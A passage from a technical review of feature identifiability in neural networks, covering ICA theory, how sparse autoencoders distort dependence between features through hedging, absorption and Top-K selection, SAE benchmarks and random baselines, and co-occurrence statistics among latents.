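For uncorrelated features with unit variance, the best linear readout from the neurons explains a share $w_a^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}w_a$ of feature $a$'s variance. Summing over all $m$ features gives the trace of an $n \times n$ identity matrix, which is $n$, so the average share is exactly $n/m$, whatever the features' directions are. With ten times as many features as neurons, the best linear readout explains on average 10% of a feature's variance, even if we know $W$ perfectly.

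A nonlinear readout can do much better than a linear one when the features are sparse. In the triangle of three on/off features, each active with probability 0.1, a linear readout explains two thirds of each feature's variance. A lookup table is wrong only when all three features are on, because it then outputs that all three are off. This happens on one input in a thousand. Sparse autoencoders rely on this kind of nonlinear readout, but they also have to learn the feature directions at the same time.

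### How many directions can the neurons determine?

If none of the features is Gaussian, $W$ is identifiable exactly when no two of its columns lie along the same line, however many features there are. Wang and Seigal cite this result from Eriksson and Koivunen (2004). If two or more features are Gaussian, their directions are ambiguous, as in the square case, but the directions of the non-Gaussian features are still determined as long as no two columns lie along the same line. So Gaussian noise in every neuron would not, in principle, hide the sparse features.

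Wang and Seigal settled the remaining case, where one feature may be Gaussian. For a direction $b$, let $bb^{\top}$ be the matrix whose entries are the products $b_i b_j$. Their theorem applies when no two columns of $W$ lie along the same line. $W$ is then identifiable if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices

$$w_1w_1^{\top},\; w_2w_2^{\top},\; \dots,\; w_mw_m^{\top}$$

equals $bb^{\top}$ for some direction $b$ that isn't along one of the columns.

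The reason is easiest to see when every non-Gaussian feature has a nonzero fourth cumulant. By the sum rule, the neurons' fourth cumulants form a four-way table with one term per feature, except the Gaussian feature, whose fourth cumulant is zero. A covariance matrix has infinitely many such splits, as rotations show, but a four-way table usually has only one. For 768 neurons and directions in general position, the split is unique for up to about 19 million features. The split gives all the non-Gaussian directions. The covariance matrix also includes the Gaussian feature, so that feature's matrix $bb^{\top}$ must be a weighted sum of the covariance matrix and the corresponding matrices for the directions already found. The condition in the theorem guarantees that only one new direction qualifies.

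A count of dimensions shows when to expect this. Symmetric $n \times n$ matrices have $n(n+1)/2$ free entries. The weighted sums fill $m$ of those dimensions, and the matrices of the form $bb^{\top}$ fill $n$. If $m + n$ is no more than $n(n+1)/2$, the two sets typically meet only at the features themselves. That gives the limit

$$m \le \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

For 768 neurons the limit is 294,528 features, or 383.5 per neuron. This is the same as the number of rotation angles above, but here it counts features. The limit is sharp for this layer size, because with one more feature, directions in general position are no longer identifiable. Even then, only the Gaussian feature's direction is in doubt, so the limit does not cap the number of sparse features that a layer's statistics can determine.

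With few neurons the limit is soon reached. Take two neurons and three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the third feature is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal show that the neurons can have exactly the same distribution if the Gaussian feature points along (1, 2) instead, because

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix} = -\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

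The construction moves Gaussian noise from one feature to another to make up the difference, so at least one non-Gaussian feature must contain Gaussian noise to begin with. A feature that is exactly zero on most inputs contains none.

The theorem also works on real data of modest dimension. Wang and Seigal cut photographs into patches of 7 by 7 pixels, treated the 49 pixels as neurons, and fitted 114 directions to each half of the data (400,000 patches per half). The two sets of directions looked alike, and the two estimates of the Gaussian direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Applying the same method to 768 neurons would require estimating 14.6 billion distinct fourth cumulants.

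Training does not draw feature directions at random, so the directions in a trained network may not be in "general position", a condition that random directions satisfy with probability one. In the opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues' networks learned, both features lie along one line, so ICA would recover their difference $s_1 - s_2$ as a single feature. Separating them requires also assuming that features are never negative. Triangles and pentagons put three or more directions in one plane, which also violates the theorem's condition, but this matters only if one of the features in that plane is Gaussian.

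Dependence among the features is a more serious problem because it adds terms to the sum rule for groups of features that vary together. The neurons' fourth cumulants then no longer split into one term per feature. A method that assumes they do will still return directions, but these may not be the features' directions.

### Ten features in two neurons

Even when all the conditions hold, the neurons' statistics may determine the directions only in the limit of unlimited data. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where two neurons carry ten independent features. The features' direction vectors are equally long and spaced 18° apart, and the features all have the same symmetric distribution, with an excess kurtosis of 4. All of this is known in advance, so an estimator has to find only the angle by which the whole arrangement is rotated. Rotating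 the arrangement by 18° leaves the neurons' statistics unchanged, so the angle has to be found only within an 18° range.

The directions form a tight frame, so the neurons' covariance matrix is the identity at every rotation. The data are visibly non-Gaussian, but their excess kurtosis is 0.6 in every direction. ICA therefore has no peak to find, and fourth moments carry no information about the angle, however many samples we take.

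Higher moments do carry information about the angle, but the signal is extremely faint. Xiao and colleagues prove that estimating the angle with an error below 4.5° at least 75% of the time takes at least about 60.3 million observations. A random guess would succeed half the time. They also construct an estimator that is guaranteed to reach this accuracy with about 15 billion observations. The number needed grows exponentially as features are added, and their bounds on the long-run rate correspond to a factor of between about 4.6 and 10.7 per feature.

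The cancellation comes from symmetry. If we measure the $k$-th cumulant of the data along a direction at angle $\varphi$, the sum rule gives

$$\kappa_k(s)\,\Big(\tfrac{2}{10}\Big)^{k/2} \sum_{j=0}^{9} \cos^k(\varphi - \theta - 18^\circ j),$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown rotation. A power $\cos^k$ is a sum of waves that complete at most $k$ cycles in a full turn. The whole expression has to repeat every 18°, because that rotation maps the ten lines onto themselves, so only waves with 0, 20, 40 or more cycles can survive. Below order 20, that leaves only the constant. For $k = 4$ the constant is $4 \times 0.04 \times 3.75 = 0.6$, as above. The twentieth cumulant is the first to depend on $\theta$.

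The same reasoning applies to Elhage and colleagues' pentagon. If its features are asymmetric, such as on/off features, the arrangement repeats every 72°, so the lowest-order cumulants that can depend on its rotation are of order five. For the triangle, the lowest order is three, or six if its features are symmetric.

This family is still a special case, because it is restricted to two dimensions and the cancellation depends on exact spacing. Xiao and colleagues note that unequal spacing can make even the covariance informative, although a slight irregularity would help only slightly. Their lower bound also doesn't cover layers with hundreds of neurons. The work is a preprint, and they disclose that they used ChatGPT to help develop and check the proofs.

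The distribution of the features matters too. Their features vary smoothly and are rarely near zero for long stretches of data, so nearly every observation mixes all ten. Suppose instead that each feature is signed and active on 1% of inputs. The covariance and fourth cumulants are just as uninformative about the rotation, but in a sample of 1,000 inputs, about 91 have exactly one active feature. Those points lie on the ten lines, so the angle is visible in a plot of the data. For very sparse features, then, a method that looks for inputs with few active features can succeed where one based on fourth cumulants fails.

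### Features that are not independent

Features in language are almost certainly not independent, so it matters how much of the assumption ICA can do without. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, replace it with pairwise mean independence. This requires that knowing one feature's value never changes the average of another:

$$E[s_i \mid s_j] = E[s_i] \quad \text{for all } i \ne j.$$

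The spread of $s_i$ may change with $s_j$, and groups of three or more features may depend on one another in other ways. This is provably enough to identify a square, invertible $W$, provided that the features' cumulants avoid certain special values.

Pairwise mean independence is a far weaker requirement than independence. For 768 features, independence requires all but 768 of the 14.6 billion distinct fourth cumulants to be zero, while pairwise mean independence requires this only of the 589,056 cumulants of the form $\kappa_{ijjj}$. Ribot and colleagues use this weaker condition in an algorithm that whitens the data and then searches for the rotation that brings those 589,056 cumulants closest to zero.

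The condition allows a common kind of dependence. Suppose $s_i = v_i\,\varepsilon_i$, where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero, and the positive scales $v_i$ are independent of them but may depend on one another. The features are then uncorrelated, but they tend to be large at the same time, as features for sports vocabulary might be in a match report. Hyvärinen describes this correlation between their squares as typical of real data, and several extensions of ICA model it explicitly.

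Pairwise mean independence doesn't always identify the features, as the two features rotated by 45° show. In their table of joint probabilities, positive and negative values of $x_1$ are equally likely for every value of $x_2$, so the two *neurons* are also pairwise mean independent. Only the features are fully independent, but the weaker condition can't distinguish them from the neurons. When fourth cumulants are used, Ribot and colleagues rule this out by requiring all the features to have different fourth cumulants. If feature 2 were active with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, its fourth cumulant would be 17 rather than 7. The neurons would then have $\kappa_{1222} = (7-17)/4 = -2.5$, which breaks the condition and leaves the features as the only answer. This requirement doesn't help with the shared-scale model $x = r\,g$, with Gaussian $g$, because its distribution is the same in every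 rotation and so has no special directions to find.

The condition can't be relaxed much further. Mean independence can hold in one direction and fail in the other. In the earlier example of $y = x^2$, knowing $y$ doesn't change the average of $x$, but knowing $x$ determines $y$. Ribot and colleagues show that if mean independence fails in even one direction for a single pair, the cumulants of any one order generally no longer determine $W$.

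For network features this is a serious restriction. Two on/off features that are mean independent have zero covariance and are therefore fully independent, so the weaker condition permits no pairwise dependence between them. Nonnegative features that occur together more often than chance can satisfy the condition only if their values are lower when they occur together. The proof also requires as many neurons as features, so it does not cover superposition.

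Hyvärinen reports that, in practice, ICA seems fairly robust to some violations of the independence its theorems assume. He explains that its outputs usually remain dependent because a linear map has a limited number of entries to adjust, while independence requires every nonlinear function of one output to be uncorrelated with every nonlinear function of another. Ribot and colleagues find in simulations that imposing full independence can make the estimates worse when the features are only mean independent. The correct rotation is still a point where ICA's objective is flat, but not necessarily where it is highest.

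## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features, or add dependence of their own?

ICA is trained to make its outputs independent, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few active latents. The autoencoder's loss doesn't measure whether the latents depend on one another, so training can turn strongly dependent features into nearly independent latents, or independent features into dependent latents, if that lowers the loss.

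### Sparsity is not independence

Take two on/off features with perpendicular directions of length one. Both are active together on 8% of inputs, and each is active alone on another 2%. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs the activations exactly, and its latents have the same dependence as the features, with a correlation of 0.78.

Now give the SAE a third latent. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the projections of the activation vector onto the two directions, and let

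$$c_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad c_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad c_{12} = \sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Each of the first two latents is active only when its feature occurs alone. The third is active only when both features occur, and its decoder direction lies halfway between those of the other two. The reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty is lower because one latent with value 1.41 replaces two latents with value 1 each. The table also gives the result for two independent features that are each active on 10% of inputs.

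| | Correlated features, two latents | Correlated features, three latents | Independent features, two latents | Independent features, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sum of latent values | 0.200 | 0.153 | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| Mean number of active latents | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Total dependence between on/off states (bits) | 0.258 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.016 |

The third latent lowers the loss in both cases. It removes nearly all the dependence when the features are correlated, but creates some when they are independent, because no two of the three latents can be active at once. An SAE with few spare latents would lower its loss most by using them for frequent pairs.

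Merging features can also pay. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when one shared latent is cheaper than several separate ones. In their model, related features such as apple, banana and pear have directions $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is a shared "fruit" direction and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to it and to one another. Suppose $k$ of them are active and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents reconstruct the input exactly and cost $\lambda k$. A single latent for $v$ costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when

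$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active features and 0.375 for three, so features that tend to occur in larger groups merge more easily. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data of this kind, the change between separate and merged latents occurred within one step of the predicted sparsity setting in 12 of 16 cases. After a merger, we cannot measure how often apple and pear occur together, because neither has its own latent. Zhang and colleagues call this merging absorption, but the term more often means that a specific latent keeps a general one from activating.

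### When does training find the right directions?

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a simplified SAE training algorithm can recover all the feature directions. The algorithm sets each latent's bias so that the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs. The proof doesn't require independent features. It does require that every input has only a few active features, that their values are nonnegative and not too small, and that their directions are nearly perpendicular. It also limits co-occurrence. For every pair of features $i$ and $j$ among $n$ features,

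$$P(j \text{ active} \mid i \text{ active}) \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Chen and colleagues tested this limit in a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active features per input and 2,048 latents. With these settings, the limit is 1/16, or about 6%. The share of features the SAE recovered fell sharply as the highest co-occurrence approached this value.

The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so the evidence that training fails above the limit comes from the simulation. The proof also assumes random Gaussian directions and far more latents than the simulation used. Still, the limit is strict for a language model. With 16,384 features it is 0.8%, while a feature for dogs would presumably be active whenever a feature for golden retrievers is. Independent features can exceed the limit too, because their conditional probability is just the second feature's activation rate,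 so a feature active on 1% of inputs would already be too frequent.

Chen and colleagues also count a dictionary as equivalent to the true one if it splits a feature among several latents whose directions combine to give the original. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of inputs, and one latent responds to half of those inputs while a second responds to the rest. The two latents are never active together, so a successful recovery can still contain negative dependence that the features don't have.

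### Hedging in narrow SAEs

An SAE for a large model probably has fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* how this affects correlated features. They trained single-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features of fixed size in 50 dimensions. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how feature 2 depended on it.

| Relation | P(2 active, given 1 active) | P(2 active, given 1 inactive) | What the latent learned |
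|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | The same mixture with a weak sparsity penalty, feature 1 only with a strong one |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

They call the mixing feature hedging. In the hierarchical case, the latent's component along feature 2 was about a quarter as large as its component along feature 1. The reconstruction error alone explains this. Suppose the latent reads and writes along one direction, proportional to feature 1 plus $t$ times feature 2, and there is no bias. When feature 1 is active, the average squared error is

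$$\frac{0.8\,t^2 + 0.2\,(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}.$$

A latent that ignores feature 2 has an error of 0.2. The error is lowest, at 0.153, when $t$ is 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because feature 2 never occurs alone, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent active more often.

The negative component in the anti-correlated case probably corrects for the decoder bias, which adds the same vector to every reconstruction. In the independent case, the bias included feature 2 at 0.2 times its full size, matching feature 2's activation rate. If the bias does the same for anti-correlated features, it adds too much of feature 2 when feature 1 is active, and the latent can subtract the excess.

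Hedging affects the latents' values as well as their directions. At $t = 0.24$, the latent has a value of 0.97 when feature 1 is active alone and 1.20 when both features are active. If several latents each include part of the same missing feature, their values will rise together whenever it is active. The missing feature is then a hidden common cause, like the one behind the three-way interactions described earlier.

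With two latents, the SAE learned both the positively correlated and the anti-correlated features correctly. Correlation therefore doesn't prevent recovery if there are enough latents, at least in this small example.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should change along those of the new latents. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this change was far greater for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it exceeded the random control even with 65,536. Comparing the change with random directions is a fairly weak test, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Old and new latents could therefore change along the same directions for reasons other than hedging.

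### Absorption in wide SAEs

More latents reduce hedging but make absorption more common. In an example from Chanin and colleagues, a latent for cities in the USA fails to activate on New York and Detroit, where a latent for the specific city is active instead. Absorption happens when one feature, the child, occurs only when another, the parent, does. The child's latent includes the parent's direction in its decoder, so the parent's latent can stay inactive. The SAE then produces the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two.

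Absorption can reverse the sign of a correlation. The hierarchical features from the single-latent experiment are an example, with the parent active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%.

| | True features | Latents after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent active | 25% | 20% |
| Child active | 5% | 5% |
| Both active | 5% | 0% |
| Correlation | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.106 | 0.017 |

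The parent feature is always present when the child feature is, but their latents never fire together. Someone who saw only the latents' activations would find that the two concepts weakly tend to exclude each other. The latents' decoder directions hint that the concepts are related, however. If the features are perpendicular and equal in size, these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and we would not expect this much overlap between latents for unrelated concepts that happen to exclude each other.

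Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. The general latents must therefore reconstruct the input without the specific ones. But each small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges more. Chanin and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting how much each group counts in the loss, though neither hedging nor absorption disappeared.

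### A fixed number of active latents

Top-K SAEs keep exactly $K$ latents active on every input, as long as at least $K$ have positive values before the selection. This makes the latents dependent whatever the features are like. Let $z_i$ be 1 when latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. The sum of the $z_i$ is always $K$, so its variance is zero:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(z_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = 0.$$

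The variances are positive, so the covariances must add up to a negative number. For $M$ interchangeable latents, the correlation of every pair is $-1/(M-1)$.

If a Top-K SAE with 3,200 latents and $K = 20$ is equally likely to activate any set of 20 latents, the correlation between any two latents' on/off states is only −0.0003, but the total dependence among all the latents is 3.5 bits. Independent features with the same activation rate, also 3,200 in number, would have exactly 20 active on only 9% of inputs. On the other 91%, the SAE has to leave out some active features or use latents for features that are absent.

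Pairwise dependence accounts for all of these 3.5 bits. The pair distributions determine the variance of the number of active latents, and a variance of zero means the number never changes. The least structured distribution that meets this condition makes all sets of 20 latents equally likely, which is the distribution we started with. A pairwise model would therefore fit perfectly, even though its interactions come from the selection rule, not the language model.

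The Top-K rule can also hide dependence. If real features tend to be active together, some inputs have many more active features than others, but the on/off states of Top-K latents can't show this because the same number are active on every input. BatchTopK has much less of this problem because it fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch, so the number can vary between inputs.

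### How well do SAEs recover known features?

Synthetic data with independent features should be the easiest case for SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) assigned 3,200 independent features random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave the SAEs as many latents as there were features, and the same average number active.

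When all features were equally frequent, the Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, recovered almost none, and neither did BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAEs, although all three types explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, Top-K recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

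The architecture whose selection rule guarantees dependent latents recovered independent features best. The independence of an SAE's latents is therefore a poor measure of how well the SAE has recovered the features.

This test is harsh in one respect, because features interfere strongly in so few dimensions. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features add noise of roughly 0.5 to the projection onto any other feature's direction. A typical active feature has a value of about 1, and dozens of inactive ones would have projections above 1 by chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the typical overlap is only about 0.02. Top-K still succeeded, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, at least when all features were equally frequent.

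*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with dependent features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Most features belong to one of 128 trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. The test also includes weaker correlations, which come from a dichotomised Gaussian and so can include interactions beyond pairs.

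The SAEs had 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and measured how well the latent's activity predicted the feature's, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best SAEs, of the Matryoshka type, scored about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. A linear readout could therefore recover most of what the SAEs missed.

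Again, the SAEs that reconstructed the activations best recovered the features poorly, as measured by F1 score. These SAEs choose their latents one at a time, each time subtracting what the chosen latent explains. Stronger correlations between features slightly lowered the F1 scores, while reconstruction improved for every type of SAE except Matryoshka, which is the pattern hedging would produce.

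The two groups disagree about which architecture is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on the same benchmark, Top-K came closest to the true directions and Matryoshka was furthest away. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain Top-K, and the two groups used different settings and measures, so the ranking is unsettled.

None of the benchmark's metrics compares the dependence between latents with the dependence between features, but we can estimate the effect of random errors. Suppose two latents each detect their own feature with 88% precision and 88% recall, and their errors are independent of everything else. For rare features, each latent then has a correlation of about 0.88 with its feature, so the correlation between the latents is about $0.88^2$, or 77%, of the correlation between the features. Random errors would weaken the dependence without changing its sign. Absorption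 and hedging are systematic errors, and no single factor would correct for them.

### Random baselines on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs with partly random weights could also pass. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping some weights at or near their random starting values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents.

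| SAE | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Chance is 0.5 in the prediction test. The editing test swaps latent values between cities such as Paris and Tokyo, and measures whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. In an automated interpretability test, a language model describes each latent and then uses the description to guess which texts activate the latent. The SAE with nearly random decoder directions scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

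Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but their summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. That summary uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across both models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for prediction and 20 of 30 for editing.

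The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. This allows a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in this space typically have about 0.02. A latent could therefore learn a good deal about a real feature and still satisfy the constraint. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which lowers that limit to 0.31, reduced explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69, but prediction fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. An SAE with a fixed decoder also still has a trained encoder, so its latents can learn when to be active.

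These baselines would be a useful control when measuring dependence. If latents co-occur in much the same way in an SAE with a random encoder as in a trained SAE, that co-occurrence is not evidence that training has found the model's features.

### The case for SAEs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the problem lies in current architectures and training methods. In their benchmark, features are linear directions by construction, and the SAEs still fail, so a wrong theory of how networks represent features can't explain the failures. Better SAEs could therefore help. The SAEs in the benchmark had only a quarter as many latents as features, so they couldn't have recovered all the features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard clean recovery by a narrow SAE as the goal.

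Chen and colleagues offer one such improvement, which gives different groups of latents different target activation rates. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reconstructed activations about as well as Top-K and learned more similar directions across training runs with different random starting points. This consistency matters for measuring dependence because if the latents change between runs, their co-occurrences presumably will too.

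SAEs might also be useful without recovering individual features, because several latents together could represent a concept that none represents alone. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in Pythia-160M. When they added a direction for a family of related words to the residual stream, the model's scores for the family's general term rose. Reversing the direction lowered the scores, and random directions had no effect. The directions of specific members worked as well as the general one, so the effect was tied to the family rather than to any single latent.

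Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers usually label and manipulate latents one at a time, which requires single latents to be meaningful. They also tested small groups by predicting concepts from the five best latents instead of one, and the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8%. But Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

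### What dependence among latents can show

We can infer little about the features from near-independence among latents. In the example with three latents, features with a correlation of 0.78 produced latents with almost no dependence, and absorption reduced the mutual information between parent and child by more than 80%. Low dependence shows that the SAE describes the activations efficiently, but it can do so without recovering the model's own variables.

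Negative dependence is also hard to interpret, because absorption, splitting, latents that represent pairs of features, and a fixed number of active latents per input all produce it. Shuffling the latents' activity while keeping each latent's activation rate and the number active on each input would show how much of the dependence the fixed number explains. Absorption should appear as overlap between decoder directions.

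Strong positive dependence is better evidence, because none of those four effects produces it directly. But two latents can also be active together because they hedge the same missing feature, their encoder directions overlap, or they tile the range of one continuous variable. Hedging should weaken as the SAE gets wider, and researchers can measure the overlap between encoder directions. A positive co-occurrence is therefore more likely to come from the model's features if it persists across SAEs with different widths, architectures and random initializations.

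## How far from independent are the learned features?

Changing the axes can't remove the dependence that remains after ICA. Quite a lot remains in word embeddings. Pairs of SAE latents look closer to independent, but weak correlations among thousands of latents can still have a large effect on the neurons.

### What ICA leaves behind in word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, trained 300-dimensional embeddings for 253,854 words with a standard method that learns which words appear near each other. They applied FastICA to the vectors and computed one number for each pair of components:

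$$E[S_i^2S_j^2] = \frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N} S_{ti}^2\,S_{tj}^2,$$

where $S_{ti}$ is the value of component $i$ for word $t$. The components have unit variance and zero correlation, so the result would be 1 if they were independent. Its excess over 1 is the joint cumulant $\kappa_{iijj}$, the same quantity that the dilution law gives for pairs of neurons.

The table shows some of the pairs, with two of the highest-scoring words for each component.

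| Component | Other component | $E[S_i^2S_j^2]$ |
|---|---|---|
| dna, proteins | acid, hydrogen | 2.32 |
| blood, organs | disorder, mental | 2.12 |
| greek, greece | goddess, gods | 2.00 |
| rabbi, talmud | judah, israelites | 1.98 |
| dishes, sauce | beer, ale | 1.93 |
| dishes, sauce | statesman, astronomer | 0.99 |
| cpu, microprocessor | population, median | 0.98 |

Components with related meanings tend to be large on the same words. For the DNA and acid pair, the words that contribute most to the excess include "ribose", "deoxyribose" and "biosynthesis", which belong to both topics. The top six words together contribute only about 5% of the excess, so a few outliers don't explain it.

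Oyama and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to judge whether the pairs were related. For each of 100 components, the model compared that component's top words with those of a strongly dependent component and a weakly dependent one. It chose the most dependent component as the closer match in 69% of comparisons and the weakly dependent one in 27%. With the fifth most dependent component in place of the most dependent, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. When they linked 150 components into a tree along the strongest dependences, related components, such as those for spacecraft, aircraft and ships, again ended up together.

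A scale shared by the whole vector can't explain the differences between pairs, because it would raise $E[S_i^2S_j^2]$ by the same amount for every pair. The measured values range from just below 1 to above 2.

However, superposition could explain this dependence even if the features are independent. If the embeddings contain more than 300 non-Gaussian features along different lines, no linear map can make 300 components independent. Suppose biochemistry is an independent signed feature whose direction lies between those of the DNA and acid components. If it is active on 1% of words and supplies a tenth of each component's variance, it adds $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 97 = 0.97$ to the pair's value, almost exactly the excess of the Greek and goddess pair. "Ribose" would then score highly on both components, just as it would if two features tended to occur together.

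Whitening forces the components to be uncorrelated, so their zero correlations are not evidence that the features are uncorrelated. In *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure*, Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2015) simulated two features with a correlation of 0.499. ICA returned components with a correlation of 0.01, while a method that allows correlated components returned 0.472. Removing a correlation also changes what the components represent. If two features $s_1$ and $s_2$ have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, the closest uncorrelated pair with unit variance is $1.12\,s_1 - 0.30\,s_2$ and $1.12\,s_2 - 0.30\,s_1$, so each component is a mixture of both features.

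These results concern a vocabulary in which each word counts once, however common it is. They show that meanings overlap within words. In a language model, two features can also occur together because both relate to the topic of a passage, even if no single word belongs to both.

### Co-occurrence among SAE latents

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, tested whether SAE latents are active together more often than expected by chance. In both GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, they found that most latents were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters whose members co-occurred more often than chance. In wider SAEs, the clusters were smaller and co-occurrence was rarer. Hedging could produce the same trend, since it also weakens as SAEs get wider. But some clusters had a clear meaning as a group. In some of these, the latents combined to express something that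 none expressed alone, and in others, several latents were active because the text was ambiguous.

Even if most pairs of latents are nearly independent, treating the whole set as independent can be badly wrong, as a simple model shows. Suppose 10,000 latents are divided equally among ten topics. Each topic comes up on a tenth of tokens, independently of the other topics. On those tokens, each of the topic's latents is active 1% of the time, independently of the rest. Every latent is then active on one token in a thousand, as in the earlier dilution example.

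Two latents from the same topic occur together on one token in 100,000, ten times as often as chance would predict. Their correlation is only 0.009 and their mutual information is 0.00002 bits, because both are so rarely active. But together, such correlations raise the variance of $K$, the number of active latents, from 10 to 100, while its mean stays at 10. For neurons with random signs on equal weights, $E[x_i^2x_j^2]$ exceeds 1 by about $\mathrm{Var}(K)/E[K]^2$, which rises from 0.1 to 1.0. In this model, nine tenths of the neurons' fourth-order dependence therefore comes from weak pairwise correlations between latents.

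Measured co-occurrence also depends heavily on the unit of text. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. If each topic in the model above lasts for a whole block, two latents from the same topic have a correlation of 0.92 across blocks, compared with 0.009 across tokens. Latents can therefore co-occur strongly within documents and still be nearly independent at individual tokens.

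Li and colleagues ran an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B for 50,000 documents, then grouped the latents by their correlations between blocks. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English. With three, the English group split roughly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

They then grouped the latents again, using only the directions of their decoder vectors. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above chance. A classifier could also predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction alone, 74 standard deviations better than with random directions. These results show that the match is real but not how strong it is, because with thousands of latents even a weak match would be many standard deviations from chance.

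*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures dependence with mutual information instead. It records whether each latent was active at all on a text sample, divides the mutual information of each pair by the geometric mean of their entropies, and links the top 1% of pairs. A clustering algorithm then finds 814 groups of at least four latents. Dividing by this mean helps with rare latents, whose mutual information is bound to be small. However, keeping a fixed 1% of pairs would produce links even if every latent were independent, so the number of groups doesn't measure how much dependence there is. Mutual information also has no sign, so latents that are active together less often than chance can be linked too.

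Statistics of this kind also can't show whether a network uses its features separately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trained SAEs on data where all combinations of concepts were equally common. Changing one latent still generally affected many concepts, although each latent had seemed to correspond to at most one. A different kind of experiment used the network's response to test directly whether an activation is just a collection of independent latents.

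### Building activations from SAE latents

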